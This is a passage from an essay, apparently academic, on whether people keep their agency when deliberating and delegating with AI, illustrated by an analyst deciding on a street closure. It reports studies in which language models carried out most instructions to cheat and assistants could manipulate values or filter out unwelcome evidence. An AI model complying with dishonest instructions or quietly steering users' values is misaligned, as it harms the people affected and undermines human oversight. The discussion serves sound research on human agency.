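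One possible solution is to insist on the fourth condition. Otto can safely accept an entry without thinking it through again because he made his judgement when he wrote it down. Some uses of AI work like this. Last spring, after a long argument with colleagues, Mara wrote down why injuries should outrank delays. If her assistant retrieves that note, she can rely on it without repeating the argument, and the judgement is still hers.

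But most of what a model writes is new, so she cannot have endorsed it earlier. Endorsing the model as a whole covers only her decision to rely on it, whereas Otto endorsed the address in his notebook as well as the notebook itself. Without the fourth condition, which requires earlier endorsement, new text could count as part of her thinking, but so could anything an outsider slipped into the store, provided she accepted it without question.

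Another solution is to train the automatic acceptance, as people do with their own memories. Someone may trust her memory for faces and doubt it for names without deciding each time. Mara might learn that the assistant summarises council minutes well but often gets other cities' crash figures wrong. With enough practice, she would read the summaries without hesitation and automatically stop at the figures. Clark recommends something close to this. Each acceptance would be automatic, but the pattern of acceptance would respond to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control requires. A colleague could test this by planting a wrong figure and seeing whether Mara notices.

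Trust of this kind takes a lot of checking to acquire. Suppose the AI gets one kind of figure wrong 5 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that 59 figures in a row are correct is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. So Mara needs about 59 checks without an error before she has good evidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. She needs another set for each kind of claim, and perhaps new ones whenever the developer updates the model. She also needs something to check against. She can look up crash figures, but not whether the AI was right to put delays before injuries. Trained trust can therefore make the AI a good part of her thinking about facts, but it protects her much less from a mistake in the ranking, which may decide whether the street closes.

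Some philosophers have thought that a tool can be part of the mind only if its user stops noticing it, as a practised user stops noticing a cane. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, deny this. Wheeler (2018), in *The Reappearing Tool*, argues that the epistemic problems of smart devices are a reason to reconsider designing tools to disappear from awareness. If they are right, Mara can keep the AI in view and still be thinking with it. This removes only part of the dilemma, because a person can notice a tool without doubting it, as Otto can be fully aware of his notebook and never question an entry.

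### AI extenders

Margondai and colleagues prefer a looser concept that does not require automatic endorsement. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, define a cognitive extender as an external element coupled to a person in a way that enables or improves her cognition, and whose absence removes all of that benefit or more. She loses more than the benefit if her own ability has declined while she relied on the element.

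The notation A[E] stands for a person A whom a tool E extends. It differs from A + E, a collective of two, and from A ← E, in which the tool replaces or overrides the person. Translation can take several of these forms. Someone who sends a novel to a translation program and gets back a finished translation has outsourced the work. But if she translates with the program every day, leaves the easy sentences to it, keeps the hard ones for herself and learns where it goes wrong, it extends her. She may then produce better translations than either she or the program could alone. On this view, checking the AI's output critically is part of using such a tool well, so it does not prevent the AI from being part of her thinking.

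The concept avoids the dilemma, but its test, whether the person thinks worse without the tool, measures only performance. An extender could greatly improve Mara's traffic forecasts while gradually taking over her choice of what to forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* raises a related possibility, that AI might let people behave as if they were more intelligent without raising their natural intelligence.

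Hernández-Orallo and Vold also require the tool to lack autonomy, since otherwise the person and the tool are collaborating. Their account fits BRAID fairly well, and CONSULT if Mara uses the assistant often enough. It excludes APPROVE, where the agent does the whole task alone. In that case, Mara may instead extend the agent, since Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept that people can extend machines. An agent that can do everything except sign an official document might use Mara for the signature. It couldn't finish without her, but her reasons need not affect its work.

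They foresaw something similar in regulation. If a law bans autonomous systems from a job, a company could give the same system to a person and call that person extended. The company would still get its automated decisions, with the person responsible for them. They call such people extended "zombies". So claiming that an AI is part of someone's mind can benefit whoever would otherwise be responsible for the AI.

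### Joint action and group agency

We could also say that Mara and the AI act together, rather than that the AI is part of her. On Bratman's account of shared action, two people paint a house together when each intends that they paint it, they fit their plans to each other's, and all this is common knowledge between them. If Mara and the AI write the recommendation this way, she keeps her own agency but has settled only part of the result. She could say "we decided", which is a weaker claim than "I decided" but a stronger one than "it decided and I signed".

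Whether an AI can be a true partner is disputed. An AI agent can adjust its plan to Mara's and even warn her that two of her instructions conflict. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo nevertheless deny that current systems are autonomous agents, and they point out that people cannot negotiate with them as they do with one another. A human colleague who abandoned the agreed plan halfway through would owe Mara an explanation. Even without a true partnership, she may have to fit her plans around the AI's, and it could still decide much of the recommendation.

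If a person and an AI form a group agent, the pair itself holds the view. In their 2011 book on group agency, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can have beliefs and goals that are not simply those of most of its members. One reason is that majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other, so to stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject.

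Even a group of two can reach a conclusion that neither member holds. Suppose Mara and the AI are considering whether to close a street to cars, and they agree that she will decide what matters most and the AI will forecast the traffic. Mara cares most about children's safety and thinks the diverted cars would endanger children at a nearby school, so on her own she would leave the street open. The AI forecasts no such danger but gives priority to avoiding delays, so it would leave the street open too. If they combine her priority with its forecast, they will decide to close the street.

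| | What matters most | Would diverted traffic endanger the school? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara alone | Injuries | Yes | Leave open |
| AI alone | Delays | No | Leave open |
| The pair, using her ranking and its forecast | Injuries | No | Close |

The outcome depends on both Mara's values and a forecast she disagreed with. If she had ranked delays first, the pair would have left the street open. The AI has not imposed its own recommendation, so it would be misleading to call this displacement. But Mara may not be able to defend the closure to the council with conviction, because she still believes it would endanger the school.

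On List and Pettit's account, a group agent has to form attitudes, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent over time. A single afternoon's chat hardly meets that standard. A transport office would come much closer if it had a fixed division of labour between analysts and AI, a record of past rulings, and a procedure for resolving contradictions. Even then, the group's agency would not guarantee Mara's, since a company can be an agent while some of its employees have almost no say in what it does.

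### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that neither extension nor social interaction describes writing in which a person's and an AI's contributions are closely interleaved. They propose the term "midtended" cognition for something between what a person intends from within and what a tool extends from outside. In their opening example, a speaker starts to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is "too…" but cannot find the next word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. An AI could supply the word just as well.

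By their definition, midtended cognition takes place when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's act of intentionally making something, and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it. It also happens at a smaller scale than conversation, inside the sentence or the brushstroke. In conversation, a person and a chatbot exchange finished pieces, such as a request and a completed email. In BRAID, Mara and the AI are conversing when they trade whole passages. When the software completes a sentence she has begun and she continues from there, their work is midtended.

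On this account, Mara is the only agent. The AI's output is structured like purposeful work because its developers trained it on things people made for a purpose, but the AI has no purposes of its own. Being the only agent doesn't guarantee that the result expresses what Mara wanted. In another example, a diner is about to order a fresh white wine when a voice in her smart glasses suggests a particular one. She likes it, has drunk it before, and might have chosen it herself if she had noticed it on the list. The same is true of two other wines on the list, but only the suggested wine's producer paid for promotion.

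The developer controls how the system is tuned to a person's history, and can tune it to the company's interests at the same time without her knowing. So this tuning may not make the system's suggestions more authentically hers, even if it seems to.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo write that someone might adopt an AI's suggestion because she was about to say the same thing, because it feels familiar, because she is lazy, or because she fears that her own standards are lower than the AI's. These reasons have different consequences for her agency, though she could feel the same sense of authorship in each case. If Mara would have accepted "inconvenient" as readily as "dangerous" to finish her sentence about the crossing, the software's choice determined what she said about it. If she was searching for "dangerous" and would have refused anything milder, the AI helped her say what she meant. Barandiaran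 and Pérez-Verdugo also suggest using the AI's suggestions to look for a direction it did not propose, so a writer can gain agency even from suggestions she rejects.

### One unit that regulates itself

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) take the idea of a single human-AI system furthest. They argue that constraining AI from outside is not enough to make it safe, because it already shapes how people direct their attention and form beliefs. In their view, people and AI should instead regulate each other as one unit. The person would remain responsible for goals, values and interpretation in context, while the AI would handle large-scale pattern-finding and rapid calculation.

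They base part of their case on System 0, a concept from Chiriatti and colleagues. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking, called System 1, from slow, deliberate thinking, called System 2. In System 0, an AI filters and arranges what a person will think about before either begins. If an agent finds 300 studies of street closures and shows Mara 12, she may assess those 12 carefully and never learn that the other 288 supported a different conclusion. Checking everything she reads would not reveal this, so a critical user can avoid automatic endorsement and still lose much of her control over the inquiry. She can regain some of it by setting the search criteria herself and reading a random sample of what the agent left out. Gutoreva and colleagues describe System 0 as a theoretical proposal that has not yet been directly tested. Librarians and newspaper editors also filter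 what people think about, so the concept needs evidence of how filtering by an AI differs.

Some object that a person and an AI cannot regulate thinking jointly because language models have no real goals or intentions. Defenders of the idea reply that their claim concerns how the interaction functions, whatever the AI is like inside. Another objection is that real coordination requires both sides to share a goal and adapt to each other at similar speeds. Defenders reply that people often coordinate well while contributing very unequally.

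The remaining objection is that existing methods of supervision are enough if designers choose a suitable level of automation and users trust it to the right degree. Gutoreva and colleagues answer that agents working over many steps disrupt supervision, and that AI can change the habits of thought a supervisor relies on. This is a fair criticism, but it also applies to their own proposal of mutual regulation, which requires Mara and the agent to influence each other. If the agent finishes before she has read anything, she can't regulate it any better than she could supervise it.

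In *Beyond cyborgs*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025) replace the idea of a pair with the "cybork", from "cyborg" and "work". They locate intelligence in a shared practice that people and machines carry out, and they think separating the two may even harm the design of good working practices. This may be sensible advice for someone designing an office, but it is less helpful to a councillor who wants to know whether Mara could have stopped a bad closure.

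Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its central terms are hard to measure. They suggest using the mutual information between a person's and an AI's decisions over time to measure how tightly the two are coupled. Suppose Mara and the AI each recommend closing half the streets they consider, and always agree. Their mutual information is 1 bit per street, the most a yes-or-no verdict allows. It would be the same whether Mara copied the AI, the AI copied Mara, or both followed the same good evidence. To tell these apart, someone would have to change the AI's verdict on the same street and see whether Mara's changed too.

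## Delegating decisions: when it uses a person's agency and when it gives it up

A patient doesn't usually lose agency by seeing a doctor. She wants to get better and doesn't know which drug would help, so she finds someone who does and takes the drug to achieve her own goal. Clients let lawyers word their contracts, and walkers follow maps, for much the same reason. People who refused all such help would probably decide less of what matters to them, because they would spend their time studying things like dosages and case law.

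Mara's use of an agent could be like this. Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts allow for it, but they don't include a way for her to decide which handovers to endorse. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked on the closely related problem of when it makes sense to let someone else's directive replace one's own weighing of the reasons.

### Raz's conditions

Raz held that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it directs, and he named this the service conception. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its conditions. Two of them matter most here:

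- The normal justification condition: the person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intended to be guided by the authority than if she did not.
- The independence condition: those reasons are such that it is better to conform to them than to decide for oneself without authority.

According to Raz, a reason can apply to someone who has never thought of it. The safety of children at the crossing is a reason for Mara even if she hasn't read the parents' letters.

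Raz wrote about commands from those with a right to rule, and an AI has no such right. But he compared following authority to taking advice and using technical devices, and thought that people stay self-reliant in all three because it is "one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another". The comparison also helps to separate CONSULT from APPROVE. Mara is taking advice if she adds the AI's traffic forecast to her own reading of the counts, but she is giving the AI authority over that question if the forecast replaces her reading. Replacing it can be sensible, because the forecast already uses the counts and she would otherwise weigh the same data twice.

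Whether the AI meets the normal justification condition depends on the question. Mara could compare its forecasts and her own for twenty earlier closures with the actual traffic. If the AI's forecasts were more accurate, she has good grounds for following it on traffic. She has no similar record for the ranking of injuries and delays. Raz also required an authority to base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. An AI that puts delays first on every street because of its training would fail this requirement even if its answer happened to be right.

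The independence condition gives a less obvious result. Raz was mainly concerned with people's freedom to shape their own lives. Someone might choose a career less wisely than software would and still be right to choose for herself. Closing a street doesn't shape Mara's own life, so the condition gives her little personal reason to keep the decision. The residents have more reason, since they may want to decide what kind of town they live in, even if the traffic plan is slightly worse. If they have left the ranking to the council and the council has left it to Mara, she isn't free to pass it on just because she would be content to.

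Suppose the AI does forecast better than Mara, but she has never checked and follows it because it is Friday afternoon. Following it serves her reasons, but only by luck, since she has not used her own judgement to decide whether to trust it. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that point the other way, and argues that authority is compatible with self-reliance only if the person reliably believes that the other conditions hold. Kirby's requirement seems right for delegation to an AI, but it is demanding, because Mara would need a long run of checks for each kind of question. Placani (2021) doubts that people can feasibly satisfy Raz's knowability condition.

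### What Mara can hand over

Mara can delegate at least five kinds of work:

- carrying out a choice, such as drafting the legal order and notifying the bus companies
- finding the options
- evaluating the options
- setting the ends, or deciding what the street should be good for
- deciding what to delegate next.

Suppose that the agent finds three options and estimates their yearly effects.

| Option | Injuries prevented | Hours of delay added |
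|---|---|---|
| Close the street all day | 6 | 30,000 |
| Close it during school hours | 4 | 8,000 |
| Build better crossings | 1 | 0 |

The best option depends on how many hours of delay are worth accepting to prevent one injury. Closing the street all day prevents two more injuries than closing it during school hours but adds 22,000 more hours of delay, so it is better only if preventing an injury is worth more than 11,000 hours. The school-hours closure is better than the crossings only if preventing an injury is worth more than about 2,700 hours. Mara could leave every figure in the table to the agent and still decide the outcome by choosing the number of hours per injury. If she instead asks the agent to "weigh the options", it has to use some number, perhaps without stating it, so she may be handing over part of the choice of ends along with the evaluation.

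The goals also determine which columns the table has. It has no column for whether children can walk to school alone, and changing how injuries are weighed against delays can't account for that.

Finding options matters too, since Mara can't choose a school-hours closure that nobody has mentioned. But a missing option is easier to correct than a hidden exchange rate. A shopkeeper might suggest the option, and she can add it as a fourth row. A hidden exchange rate would distort her assessment of the new option too.

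Deciding what to delegate next affects which later decisions a person sees. The agent might sort next year's streets into routine cases, which it completes, and hard ones, which it sends to Mara. If it wrongly classes a street as routine, she never sees the street and can't correct the mistake. Coding agents already do some of this sorting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on complex tasks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of the cases where the agent stopped, it was offering the user a choice between approaches. Such stops can return important decisions to a person, but the agent chooses which ones.

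So far, people seem to keep many of the decisions that bear most on their agency. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or the agent. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Like the count of Mara's thousand small choices, these percentages weight every decision equally. The analysis also left out sessions without a person taking part, which are a substantial share of use.

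People who hand over more work don't necessarily decide less. In the same data, a typical instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. The classifier rated people as expert partly because they gave precise directions and said what to verify. An expert may give the agent more work at a time because she has already decided what it should achieve.

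### How delegation can erode

Even a well-planned delegation can change over time. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But her skills fade without practice, and she often has to take over in unusual and difficult conditions. She also lacks the up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state that she would have gained by controlling it herself.

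An operator cannot monitor a system effectively for long when almost nothing happens. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than she does, she is also badly placed to tell whether a particular decision is correct. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

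The same could happen to Mara in four steps. First, she stops reading crash records herself because the agent summarises them well. After a year without practice, she no longer notices when a summary leaves out near misses. She still reads and signs each draft, but she only corrects the wording, so her approval has become a formality. By then, the council is used to receiving 60 recommendations a year instead of 12. Mara still has the formal right to do the weighing herself again, but she could hardly use it, because at a month per street the council would need five analysts to keep up.

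Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, observe that people rarely think deliberately about what to hand over, and that the convenience of generative AI encourages them to hand over more. They distinguish harmless outsourcing of routine work from offloading the reasoning that builds a person's understanding. Their example of offloading is a student who submits a polished article and then can't defend its main argument. Formatting a reference list would be outsourcing for almost anyone, but drafting an argument might be routine for Mara and essential practice for a new colleague.

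Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that deskilling comes partly from what she calls "capacity-hostile environments", in which AI makes it harder for people to develop their abilities. If so, telling Mara to be more careful won't be enough, especially if other cities are delegating faster. The council would have to give her time to do some streets without the agent.

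People can set limits on what they delegate, so erosion isn't inevitable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51 per cent said they worked without one when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. But Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system learned their skills by doing the work manually, and later generations won't have those skills. An encouraging trial with analysts who spent ten years reading crash records may therefore reveal little about analysts who start with the agent.

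### How people delegate now

People in the same profession can delegate in different ways. Yang and Ma interviewed academics whose relationships with AI ranged from "instrumental reliance" to "epistemic abstention". The academics differed in how much they trusted the AI and how they assessed its answers.

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied such differences in a field experiment with management consultants, described in their 2025 working paper, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*. According to AllMind's *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, the 244 consultants used GPT-4 in nearly 5,000 interactions. About 60 per cent were "cyborgs", who worked back and forth with the AI much as Mara does in BRAID. About 14 per cent were "centaurs", who kept control of the analysis and used the AI selectively, as in CONSULT. The other 27 per cent were "self-automators", who handed most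 of the work over. The self-automators were the fastest and produced polished results, but they developed their skills less. The centaurs were the most accurate.

Fortune (2026) reports that some cyborgs tried to check the AI's answers by asking it to review its own work, then accepted its confident justifications of wrong answers. If Mara's only way of checking the AI is to ask it, she could question it all afternoon and still end up relying on its judgement. Consultants who already knew the subject well may have been more likely to work as centaurs, so the results don't show that a cyborg would become more accurate by working like a centaur. In MIT Sloan's account of the study, Kellogg, one of the researchers, suggests that companies could have people answer set questions before they start a conversation with an AI. Mara might write down her ranking of injuries and delays then, so that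 she can compare the draft with it.

In Anthropic's February 2026 report, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. On this reading, experienced users keep control of the agent and exercise it more effectively.

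That interpretation is plausible, but the figures could also reflect weaker control. If people stop approving actions beforehand, more mistakes will get far enough to need interrupting, and the records don't show how many mistakes went unnoticed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after ten.

A survey by Wu and colleagues is less reassuring. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as letting the agent run commands or read sensitive files. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Awareness of the risks didn't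 seem to help either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported knowing of none. These results are self-reported and can't establish cause and effect.

Mara, too, can read every sentence of a draft without checking what the agent left out. Developers who compared the changes to their code line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. A list of what the agent searched for and left out might help Mara in the same way.

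### Vague instructions and dishonest results

People can also use delegation to avoid making a decision they would find uncomfortable. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point in the reported results. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

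In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

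A second study with 801 people let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did so, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. This may exaggerate the drop to 15 per cent. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured honesty by the reported die rolls, so the classification can't explain the whole difference.

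Someone who turns the dial to profit keeps her agency in one respect, because the machine does what she wants. But she never has to decide to report a particular three as a six, and the people who had to make that decision themselves nearly always reported honestly. With the dial, her wish for money can determine the result without her having to weigh it against her standard of honesty. On Frankfurt's account, this reduces her agency if she would rather not be moved by that wish.

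Mara could do something similar without intending to deceive anyone. If she tells the agent to make the recommendation "as persuasive as possible", it might leave out the school on the diversion route, which she would probably have refused to do herself.

A human assistant might also refuse. In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and Köbis and colleagues gave them to people and to four language models from 2023 and 2024. In the die task and a similar task about tax, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. The most effective way to prevent cheating was to explicitly forbid the specific kind at the end of the instructions. The exact rates may not hold for current models, but the experiments show that delegating to a compliant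 agent can remove the possibility of refusal. When a colleague refuses to delete the paragraph about the school, Mara has to decide openly whether she wants it deleted.

### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

Suppose the council closes the street, a diverted car injures a child outside the school, and the agent turns out to have misread a map. Mara could not have foreseen that error. The developer had never heard of the street, and nobody can sensibly punish the agent.

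The philosopher Andreas Matthias described such cases in 2004 as a responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough, and that nobody may have enough control over machines that learn. One could reply that Mara controlled whether to rely on the agent and knew that agents make mistakes. A driver who knows his brakes are bad is to blame for a crash even if he couldn't predict at which corner they would fail. This reply works when someone was careless. If Mara and the developer both took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame, although the council may still owe the family compensation.

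AIhub warns that treating a system's ability to run by itself as moral agency helps deflect responsibility, while workers whose labour goes unseen can still be held liable. So organisations may respond to a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. For example, the council might blame Mara because her signature is on the recommendation, whether or not she had control.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility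 for its effects.

An arrangement can meet either condition without the other. If the agent changes its recommendation whenever Mara changes her ranking, but nobody involved understands how it makes its forecasts, it may track her reasons while its errors trace back to no one. Or an engineer may understand the agent thoroughly and accept responsibility for it, even though its recommendations don't change with Mara's ranking.

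Organisations can also meet both conditions in appearance only. The agent might print Mara's priorities at the top of every draft without using them to reach its conclusion. The council might name her as the responsible officer after a one-hour course on the software. Even full compliance wouldn't guarantee her own agency, because the "relevant people" who control the system could be the mayor and the developer, which may leave her with nothing to decide.

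### Criteria that people can meet in form only

*The coalescent architecture of agency* (2026) focuses more directly on the person working with the AI. It proposes four criteria for predicting whether human agency will persist or erode, but each could be met in a way that would satisfy an auditor without giving Mara any control.

| Criterion | How Mara could meet it in form only |
|---|---|
| Domain understanding | She has a degree in transport planning but hasn't read a crash record for three years |
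| Capacity for critical evaluation | She comments on every draft, but only on its style |
| Authority to override | She may reject any draft, but must then write a replacement by the same evening |
| Attribution of responsibility | Her name is on the cover, but she can't see or change the agent's instructions |

The criteria also depend on each other. Mara can't use her authority to override effectively if she no longer understands the subject, and holding her responsible is unfair if she can't override. *Behind the Paper* proposes a different set of four criteria: initiative, decision scope, oversight and responsibility attribution. These describe how an organisation has arranged the work, so applying them would show that the agent chooses which streets reach Mara, which the coalescent criteria could miss. But they don't cover whether she knows enough to supervise the agent.

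Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) instead test the AI in *HumanAgencyBench*. They used a language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours they think support agency, then sent the messages to 25 models. Another model scored each reply, starting from 10 points and subtracting for specific faults. For example, a reply lost 7 points if it gave the complete answer to a student who had asked for guidance. The table shows the average scores and ways Mara's assistant could display each behaviour without supporting her agency.

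| Behaviour | Average score | How an assistant could show it in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% | It asks which date format the council prefers, but not how Mara ranks injuries and delays |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% | It accepts her ranking, then cites only studies in which closures cause long delays |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% | It corrects a misspelt street name and leaves a false claim about traffic |
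| Deferring important decisions | 39.2% | It tells her the choice is hers after describing only one option as responsible |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% | It asks guiding questions that already contain the answers |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% | It reminds her that it is only software, then calls itself her closest colleague |

The scoring would catch some of these. An assistant loses 4 points if its questions miss the most important unknown, so asking about the date format wouldn't earn full marks. But Sturgeon and colleagues scored only single replies, which can't reveal a slow change in what Mara accepts over a year. The test for value manipulation used deliberately odd values, such as a strong preference for palindromes, so it may not predict how an assistant would treat her ranking of injuries and delays. People also disagreed considerably when scoring the same replies,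 although the scoring model's scores matched their average moderately well.

A high score isn't always good for agency either. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against trying to maximise the scores, and note that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. In the test for deferring important decisions, the imaginary users even ask the AI to decide for them and give reasons why it should. Handing the decision back is reasonable protection for someone who is stressed and wants to be rid of a career choice. But if Mara has checked an assistant's forecasts against twenty closed streets and decided to follow them, an assistant that keeps handing the forecast back to her is overruling a decision she had good reason to make.

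## Feeling like the author and acting on one's own values

Mara's own report may not settle whether she decided about the street or the AI displaced her. Asking her is the simplest test, and she knows better than anyone how she weighed the parents' letters against the traffic counts. But her answer depends partly on what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of bringing about an action or its outcome. In experiments, this feeling follows actual control well when people can see who does what, and much less well when they can't.

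### How psychologists measure the feeling

Researchers can measure the feeling of control directly by asking people to rate it, for example from 1 to 7. Since people may report what they think they ought to feel, researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People who press a key and hear a tone a moment later tend to judge the gap as shorter than an equal gap between two events they had no part in. The usual interpretation is that the gap seems shorter because they experience the tone as their own doing.

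Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a plane. Avoiding another aircraft on its path meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. Depending on the condition, the participant did all three steps, only the last two, only the button press, or nothing, and the autopilot did the rest. Participants then estimated the time between the command and a message about whether it had worked. The more the autopilot did, the longer their estimates were and the less they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

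Participants pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, so the press alone can't explain the differences among those three. Choosing the heading and entering it seem to have added to the feeling of control. By analogy, signing a recommendation in APPROVE should feel less like Mara's own act than signing one she had worked out herself. But the sample was small, and automation made no significant difference to the time estimates at the shortest delay, three quarters of a second. Participants also knew which steps the autopilot was performing, whereas in BRAID Mara often can't tell which of her ideas the AI prompted.

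Researchers also dispute what binding measures. In a 2019 virtual reality experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button, which suggests that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether or not they intended the cause.

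Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this. In their first experiment, 26 people judged the gap to be 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when they watched the hand. Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that intention does matter. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events, and found no evidence that binding depends on intention.

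The dispute matters less for Mara than it may seem, because even if Wiesing and Zimmermann are right, binding shows at most that someone intended a movement, and Mara intends every keystroke whether or not the argument she is typing is hers. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole field, arguing that researchers have mostly measured the feeling of moving one's body or causing an external effect. They have rarely measured the feeling of having made a decision, which Kong expects generative AI to influence. Kong also notes that ratings and binding often don't correlate, so they may not measure the same thing.

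### Feeling in control without being in control

In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published an experiment inspired by the Ouija board. Each of 51 students and a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, moved a cursor together using a small board mounted on a computer mouse. They moved it over a picture of about fifty small objects, stopping about every 30 seconds. The student heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On four trials, the partner was told to steer the cursor to the swan or another named object and stop there. After each stop, the student rated how much they had intended it, from 0 to 100.

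Students rated these forced stops at 52 on average, close to the 56 they gave stops they were free to make. Their ratings were higher when they heard the object's name one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer they willed an action when a matching thought comes just before it and they see no other obvious cause.

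The experiment shows less than this conclusion suggests. A rating of 52 is near the middle of a scale that ran from allowing the stop to intending it, so the students were not claiming full authorship. They also had their fingers on the board throughout, so they may have been reporting their part in a joint movement. The partner sometimes couldn't force the stop, which left between 27 and 40 usable answers at each timing. But the effect of timing is relevant to writing with an AI. Mara may be thinking vaguely about deliveries when the software suggests a sentence about early-morning deliveries. Because her thought came first and the sentence matches it, she may feel that she was about to write it, whether or not she was.

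*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) found that help from a machine raised people's feeling of control. Sixty people, thirty in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. They were not told that software reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. At 90 per cent automation, for example, a cursor that would have been ten centimetres off target appeared one centimetre off. This is policy blending with a weight of 0.9 on a machine that makes no errors.

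| Automation | Felt control, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference |
| 95% and 100% | Lower |

Participants also rated their own performance higher at each of these levels than with no help. They seem to have taken some of the machine's success as evidence of their own control. The study found no difference in the feeling of control between 66 and 90 per cent help, but thirty people are too few to rule out a small change. Still, people whose movements counted for only a tenth of the usual amount did not clearly notice that they had lost control.

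In the flight simulator, by contrast, people felt less in control with each step the autopilot took over. One likely reason is that the steps were separate and visible, whereas the joystick software blended its help into a continuous movement. Ueda and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which assistance raised felt control even when people knew about it, so ignorance of the help isn't the whole explanation. BRAID resembles the joystick task in that Mara keeps typing and choosing while the text gets better. She could credit herself with the improvement even though she knows the AI is contributing.

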